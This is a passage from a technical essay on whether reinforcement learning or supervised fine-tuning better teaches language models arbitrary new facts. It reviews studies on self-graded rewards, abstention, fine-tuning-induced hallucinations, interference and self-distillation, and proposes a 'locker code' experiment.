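Across both policies and all three question sets, training with the policy's own vote as the grader scored on average 0.2 points below training with the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). This is strong evidence against attributing an improvement on new questions to knowledge from the answer key. Qwen improved by six points on PopQA with a grader that had only Qwen's own earlier answers.

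The method depends on how well agreement among the policy's samples predicts whether an answer is right. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of 32 samples agreed. A threshold of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers that most samples agreed on, and the policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Setting the threshold well requires some questions with known answers.

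Comparing the vote with the answer key also makes the vote look slightly better than it is. On Natural Questions, the key graded by matching strings against short reference answers, and it rejected 37–39% of correct answers. The rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, and four of the six Qwen runs learned to answer "I don't know" to everything. Better-informed graders did beat the vote, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 2.0 points and the judge shown the reference by 3.1.

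Self-grading could also be a control in the locker test, alongside the random-reward arm, because the policy's earlier samples contain no information about the true codes.

### What a refusal can hide

Llama could still name most of the former states' capitals that it had refused to give. Yue and Vance blocked the first token of "I don't know" during decoding and let the model continue, repeating this if it refused another way. Across the policies trained with four strict judges, Llama then gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused, and Qwen did so for 90%. The answer was usually the same as before training.

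Blocking refusals can also reveal a real loss of knowledge. The four Qwen runs that refused everything on Natural Questions answered only 4% of the questions correctly when forced to answer, compared with 26% for the untrained policy. A refusal alone is weak evidence of whether the fact is still in the weights.

Refusals can also spoil the locker test during training. If "I don't know" earns 0.5, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average. The policy would learn to stop guessing, so it would never find the code. The experimenter should give refusals no reward and instruct the policy to answer with a number.

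A policy trained with a right-or-wrong reward can score higher simply because it attempts more questions. In *TruthRL* (2025), refusals on factual questions quickly fell to nearly zero when the reward treated a refusal like an error. When refusals instead received a reward between those for right and wrong answers, the model kept refusing some questions. If, before training, a policy refused every question about who owns a boat, and afterwards it guessed, its accuracy would rise from 0% to 50% although it had learned nothing about anyone.

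Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate willingness to answer from better answers. They compare models that answer the same share of questions, called the coverage c. The error rate among the answered questions is then

error rate = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the error rate of the starting model when it answers every question. A is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of refused questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

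Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. The trained model answers 50 and refuses 50, including 35 that the starting model got wrong. Among the questions it answers, it corrects three more errors than it introduces. The formula gives 0.8 − 0.06 − 0.7 = 0.04, or two errors in 50 answers. Of the 38 errors eliminated, 35 are eliminated by refusing to answer.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to models trained with TruthRL's three-valued reward. On average, the starting model would have got 84.3% of the questions that these models refused wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a method that left the starting model unchanged and withheld the answers on which its samples disagreed most in meaning. This supports Yue and Vance's finding that training chooses no better than a vote. But the trained models also answered better, with an average A of about 5%, so the gains didn't come only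 from refusing.

In the locker test, the experimenter can block refusals before and after training, which sets c to 1. The last term of the formula then disappears, and the error rate can fall only if the policy gives more correct codes. The experimenter still needs the second answer key to rule out gains from the answer format.

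## Supervised fine-tuning on new facts and the hallucinations it causes

SFT avoids most of these complications by giving the policy the answer directly. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, SFT taught the model most of the planted codes, while GRPO taught it none. But a model that learns new facts through SFT often starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Researchers call these errors hallucinations and usually measure them as lost accuracy on facts the model already knew. A comparison of SFT with RL has to count these errors as well as the codes learned.

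### Sorting facts by what the model already knew

Most work on the problem builds on *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on Wikidata, and asked Google's PaLM 2-S each one with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

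| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer never right, but a random sample sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

This sorting would fail on locker codes. If each of the 170 answers had a 1% chance of matching the code, there would be an 82% chance that at least one did, and the code would then count as known to some degree. The sorting works better for questions with many possible answers. No matter how Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other facts, it answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

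They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of Unknown facts. The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after 5–10 passes, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned the whole training set, and the more Unknown facts the set contained, the worse the model did on the test.

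A simple formula fits the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of Known facts that the model has learned so far, and U is the same fraction for Unknown facts. Learning a training set of only Unknown facts lowers the predicted accuracy from 36.9% to 28.6%. The drop was a little over a third as large on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

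Accuracy on well-known facts can drop more than the average shows. When the training set contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. The SFT arm of the locker experiment would also train only on unknown facts.

Gekhman and colleagues chose not to use invented facts. New facts usually concern people or places that already appear in a model's training data, so the researchers thought invented people would represent only a small part of new knowledge. Inventing facts about real people would often change the model's existing knowledge instead of adding to it. These were good reasons for their purpose, but because they didn't test invented facts, we can't assume the same rate of damage for locker codes.

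### When the damage appears

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones, and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, while the model was learning the expected form of an answer. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96%, so fine-tuning by itself wasn't the cause. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11–12 points lower when trained on both kinds of facts than when trained only on known ones.

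Accuracy fell more on less secure knowledge, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts in the smallest model. On WeaklyKnown facts, however, accuracy fell from about 15% to 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone, but stayed near 14% after training on the mixture. WeaklyKnown facts are similar to latent facts, so SFT on familiar answers may make latent facts even harder to recall. This could partly explain SFT's weak gains on real trivia.

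Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. Because they controlled all the training data, they didn't have to estimate what a model knew. As soon as a model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also began making overconfident predictions about people who weren't in that data.

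The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it had forgotten much of what it knew about the original people but learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the forgetting worse. Mixing old biographies into the training text, a method called replay, helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the initial drop. *InstructReplay* (2026) similarly replays assistant replies while a model learns facts, to protect its general behaviour.

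So damage can come before learning, whereas in the experiments on real facts it mostly grew as the model learned. A likely reason is that the small model had been trained only on biographies, and the new ones differed from the old ones only in their details. Stopping training early worked well for Gekhman and colleagues but would have worked poorly here.

### Which questions suffer

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied how these hallucinations spread. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. Before fine-tuning, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of these people, and kept half of those people for testing.

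In one set of runs, the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as majors, were only about unknown people, while the questions about the other three attributes were about known people. Accuracy for the test people fell by more than half on the first attribute. It fell much less on the other three, where the training questions about known people helped to protect it. Accuracy on real questions based on Wikidata, which had no such protection, fell more than it did on those three attributes.

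A few unknown people did little harm as long as the training set also contained known people for the same attribute. Without those known people, even a small number of unknown ones caused severe losses. Locker codes would be an attribute with no known examples, but the policy has no real locker codes to forget, so the experimenter has to look for damage in its answers to other questions.

Questions worded like the training questions are the best place to look for these hallucinations. Dang and colleagues taught a model new facts through one reasoning task and tested it on rewritten versions of the task. Accuracy fell by 25.6 points on the original wording, 16.6 points on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and only 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning but different words. After SFT on "What is Ilse Marrant's locker code?", an experimenter could ask "What is France's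 dialling code?", since a policy that used to answer 33 might now answer 49.

Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, saves some known facts for the end of training. When known facts made up the last fifth of the training data, the model was almost as accurate on the invented people as one trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same facts in with the rest worked less well. But the researchers usually trained for only three passes, and they describe 20 as enough to learn most of the new facts. KnownPatch's success on old facts therefore doesn't show that a model can also keep many new ones.

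### Guessing, overwriting and interference

One explanation for the damage is that SFT teaches a model to guess. Every training example gives an answer, even when the model has no basis for it, so the model learns to produce answers without relying on what it knows. John Schulman suggested this in 2023, and Gekhman and colleagues favoured it because the harm spread to seemingly unrelated questions. Another possibility is that the model has limited room for facts, so new ones overwrite old ones. Kaplan and colleagues argue for interference, where updating the model on one subject also changes its answers about subjects it represents similarly.

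They tested these ideas by assigning invented places to randomly chosen real countries. The places had either names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), or random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts either way. Accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but by no more than 4 points with identifiers, for any number of places from a thousand to a million.

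The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of the name-like ones with random pieces. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each name was to its representations of real cities.

| Names of 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
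| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Built from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence against simple overwriting, because a million facts about identifiers should need about as much room as a million facts about Bergadena and the like. It is weaker evidence against guessing, because a random string in a name could act as a marker, so that the model learns to guess only when one appears.

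The mathematics of interference is fairly simple. Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's memory as a matrix that turns a vector for the subject, k, into a score for each possible answer, which has its own vector, u. One training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. If the subjects' vectors are at right angles, the last factor is zero and the update does not affect the old fact. Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan.

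Over M new facts these changes partly cancel, and their typical size grows with

η × √(M × average squared overlap / d)

where d is the number of dimensions in the vectors. The model forgets an old fact when the change exceeds the lead that the right answer had over its nearest rival. Uncertain facts have a smaller lead, which fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts. The theory predicts which facts will suffer more, but not exact losses.

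The choice of invented names therefore matters for the locker test. Tan and colleagues gave their codes to subjects such as "user80400", which looks more like a random identifier than a person's name. SFT on facts about such subjects might do very little damage, so using them in the comparison could make SFT look safer than it is. A realistic name such as Ilse Marrant is a better choice. The kind of answer seems to matter much less, because Kaplan and colleagues found nearly the same losses whether the countries in the answers were real, invented or replaced by random identifiers.

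Researchers disagree about which part of the network causes these hallucinations. Dang and colleagues found that the model's attention to the person's name fell as its errors increased. They also found that penalizing changes in the attention layers' output reduced errors on the affected attribute and on real questions. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable, and they reproduced the main effects in a toy network with no attention layers. They attribute these effects to new facts corrupting the associations stored in the feed-forward layers.

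Kaplan and colleagues' results mostly support the feed-forward explanation. Training only the feed-forward layers taught the model 94% of the new facts and caused as much forgetting as ordinary SFT, while training only the attention layers taught it 1% and caused almost no forgetting. Dang and colleagues could still be right that attention contributes, since attention patterns can shift when the layers around them change.

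Other explanations concern the training text. *MixSD* (2026) attributes forgetting to target answers that the model would be unlikely to write. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simple theoretical model, that fitting the style of correct examples can disturb earlier predictions. A bare "49" has no style to fit, but it is deliberately improbable, and rewording cannot make it more likely without losing the fact.

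An error after fine-tuning also doesn't prove that the model has lost the old fact. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) distinguishes three cases: the model has lost the fact, it can still recognise the fact but fails to state it, or it gives the right answer in a form that the scoring rejects. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgetting they measured may be a failure of recall.

### Learning new facts while keeping the old answers

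Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is *self-distillation*. They train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the form of the answers, and freeze a copy as the teacher. Training then continues on the full mixture with the loss

loss = ordinary SFT loss + λ × KL divergence from the teacher's predictions

The KL term discourages the model from changing its predictions more than the new facts require. With λ = 1, the model learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. Its accuracy on known facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak, compared with about 15 points under ordinary SFT. A larger λ preserved more of this accuracy but slowed the learning of new facts.

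Penalising changes in the weights worked much less well. Applying the KL term only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens protected old facts about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

Self-distillation also worked on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary SFT and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

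Self-distillation is closely related to the KL penalty in RL, which also ties the policy to a frozen copy. The main difference is that RL usually applies the penalty to answers the policy samples, while Kaplan and colleagues applied it to the given training text. Many RL recipes therefore already include a version of this remedy, which gives them an advantage over plain SFT that doesn't come from the reward.

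Other remedies prevent the model from learning the new facts. Training only the attention layers does this, and so do the methods in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which keep the training data within what the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues tried replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8% at the early peak. But it answered only 58.7% of all questions, so the share it got right overall fell to about 36%. These methods are useful for making an assistant reliable, but they can't teach it a new fact such as a locker code.

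### Default guesses in policies and reward models

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, study a different kind of error, the false answers a model gives about things it never knew. They propose that fine-tuning teaches the model one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions. The blind guess is the distribution of answers that, without using the content of the question, gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples.

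In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. When the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards the same split. When those answers were spread evenly over the four letters, the predictions were too.

RL can cause the same kind of hallucination, depending on the reward. In one set of runs, a right answer scored 2 points, while a wrong answer or a refusal scored −3. A random guess among four options then scores −1.75 on average, which is better than refusing, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When a refusal scored 0 instead, the model increasingly refused.

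SFT on 100 locker codes should likewise teach a policy to answer with some two-digit number for anyone it hasn't heard of. RL would do the same if a match earned a point and a refusal earned nothing. Asking about the 50 people whom no training question mentions could measure this, provided the test prompt allows the policy to say it doesn't know.

RL may also reinforce false statements more directly. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that GRPO can make a model memorise its own false statements, especially on the hardest questions. One reason is that GRPO gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when few others in its group earn the reward. After this reinforcement, models were also less likely to choose "None of the above". A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), also reports that RL makes models less likely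 to abstain.

Kang and colleagues found that reward models trained to judge whether answers were correct also guess when a claim is unfamiliar. If all the unfamiliar training examples were true, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, and if they were all false, it gave low ones. Pappu and colleagues' reward model saw only "good" examples of randomly chosen lines, so it may have learned to give high scores to any unfamiliar line of that kind.

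To avoid inflated scores, Kang and colleagues trained a "conservative" reward model on answers sampled from the same base model it was built on. The base model usually gets a fact wrong when it doesn't know it, so most of the unfamiliar claims in the training data are false. A comparison reward model, trained on answers from GPT-3.5, greatly overrated unfamiliar claims. In tests on biographies and plot summaries, RL with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false statements and about as many true ones. The policy had mostly learned to leave out doubtful details, which makes it more reliable but doesn't give it the reward model's knowledge.

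### Putting the right answer into the RL group

Hou, An and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the directness of SFT with RL in *From Memorization to Absorption*. They built two document collections, Blank and Counter. Blank has 776 passages and wiki pages on subjects that Qwen3-4B knew little or nothing about, many of them written after its training data ended. Counter has 252 wiki-style pages in which another model replaced names, dates and other facts with consistent false ones. The test questions ask for a single fact, several facts at once, or an inference, such as someone's age from two dates.

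Their method first runs SFT on questions and answers that the model extracts from the documents. The model then writes more varied questions and correct answers while reading each document. In the last stage, the policy answers these questions without the document, and the program adds the correct answer to each group of eight samples.

If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, eight wrong samples and one inserted right answer have a mean reward of 1/9. Hou and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the inserted answer gets an advantage of about 0.89. The program weights an ordinary SFT update by this advantage. Once all eight samples are also right, the advantage is zero and the SFT update stops. The actual rewards also included points for format and for word overlap with the correct answer.

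The table shows the average accuracy across the three question types. LUFFY is an earlier method that also adds correct answers to the group.

| Method in the last stage | Blank | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| SFT | 14.1% | 19.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 1.8% | 14.2% |
| LUFFY | 20.4% | 29.6% |
| GRPO with inserted answers | 35.1% | 43.7% |

The new method answered 31.7% of the Blank questions that required inference correctly, compared with 9.3% for SFT. The strongest SFT-based competitor was slightly better on single facts (54.5% against 52.5%), but it got only 7.1% of the inference questions right. The training method seems to affect how well a model can draw inferences from the facts it learns.

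None of this counts as learning from a verifier's private knowledge. Inserting "49" into the group gives the policy the answer as training text, just as SFT does, and the policy already saw the facts in the earlier stages. The reward only sets how strongly the policy is trained on them.

The collapse under plain GRPO fits the argument that a policy can't learn answers it never samples. But a lack of reward alone would have left the model as it was after the first stage. On single facts from Blank, it ended at 5.3%, below the untrained model's 11.4%, so something must have made it worse. One possible cause is the partial credit for format and word overlap, which a wrong answer could also earn. Hou and colleagues also report a KL weight of 5, far above the usual range. If plain GRPO used it too, then by the rough formula for the penalised optimum, training could raise the odds of a perfect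 answer, which scores 2 points, over one that scores nothing by a factor of only about 1.5. The result is therefore poor evidence about what GRPO could learn with gentler settings.

### Damage per fact learned

Several studies find that models forget less when trained with RL than with SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports this for GRPO across several tasks and models. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds the same even when both methods reach similar performance on the new task. It also finds that the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. In its experiments, a model trained with SFT on an RL-trained model's answers forgot no more than the RL-trained model did. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on how the trained model behaves than on which algorithm trained it.

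These results concern new tasks, which a model can learn well through RL. With arbitrary facts, RL may cause little forgetting only because the model learns so little.

The same problem affects comparisons between supervised methods. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that updates only a few rows of an added memory. The method improved a small model's score on medical questions by 2.5 points and changed its results on two tests of older abilities by only about 1 point. LoRA and full fine-tuning damaged the older abilities more but also taught the model more, so we can't tell whether the new method caused less forgetting only because it taught the model less.

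A fair comparison has to hold the number of facts learned constant. Kaplan and colleagues nearly did this for supervised methods, since their best settings all learned between 91% and 95% of the 8,000 new facts. The last column of the table shows the fall from the 93% peak per thousand new facts learned.

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts | Points lost per 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
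| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% | 2.0 |
| Penalty on moving any weight | 94.9% | 80.9% | 1.6 |
| Penalty on moving important weights | 94.8% | 82.6% | 1.4 |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% | 1.3 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% | 0.3 |

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) also compares supervised methods and reports less forgetting at a similar level of learning. No published study appears to compare RL with SFT at an equal number of new facts learned. Hou and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same questions, but the models learned different amounts. The researchers leave forgetting over repeated rounds as an open question.

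I doubt that RL would do much less damage than SFT when teaching locker codes. On a task with many good answers, RL can settle on one close to what the policy already does, but Ilse Marrant's question has only one right answer. A policy that starts by guessing evenly and ends up certain of 49 has a KL divergence of 6.64 bits from its starting point on that question, whichever method trained it. RFT should do about as much damage as SFT, because both would train on the same text. GRPO is harder to predict, since it also lowers the probability of wrong guesses and needs many more updates to learn a code.

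An experiment could settle this with about 1,000 invented people who have ordinary-looking names, because the damage from 100 codes might be too small to detect. RFT with 64 guesses per person would find about 470 of the codes, and SFT could then train on exactly those. GRPO would need enough guesses to learn a similar number. Either all the arms should have a KL penalty of the same strength, or none should have one.

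Throughout training, the experimenter would record how many codes each policy had learned and how accurately it answered questions about real people and places, including some worded like the locker questions. Comparing the policies when each has learned 100, 200 or 400 codes is safer than dividing the total loss in accuracy by the total number of codes learned, because Zucchet and colleagues' model lost old facts before it had learned many new ones. If the GRPO policy has lost less accuracy than the SFT policy at the same number of codes, reward-only training avoids some of the damage. If the losses are equal, RL on arbitrary facts has looked harmless only because it taught so few of them.
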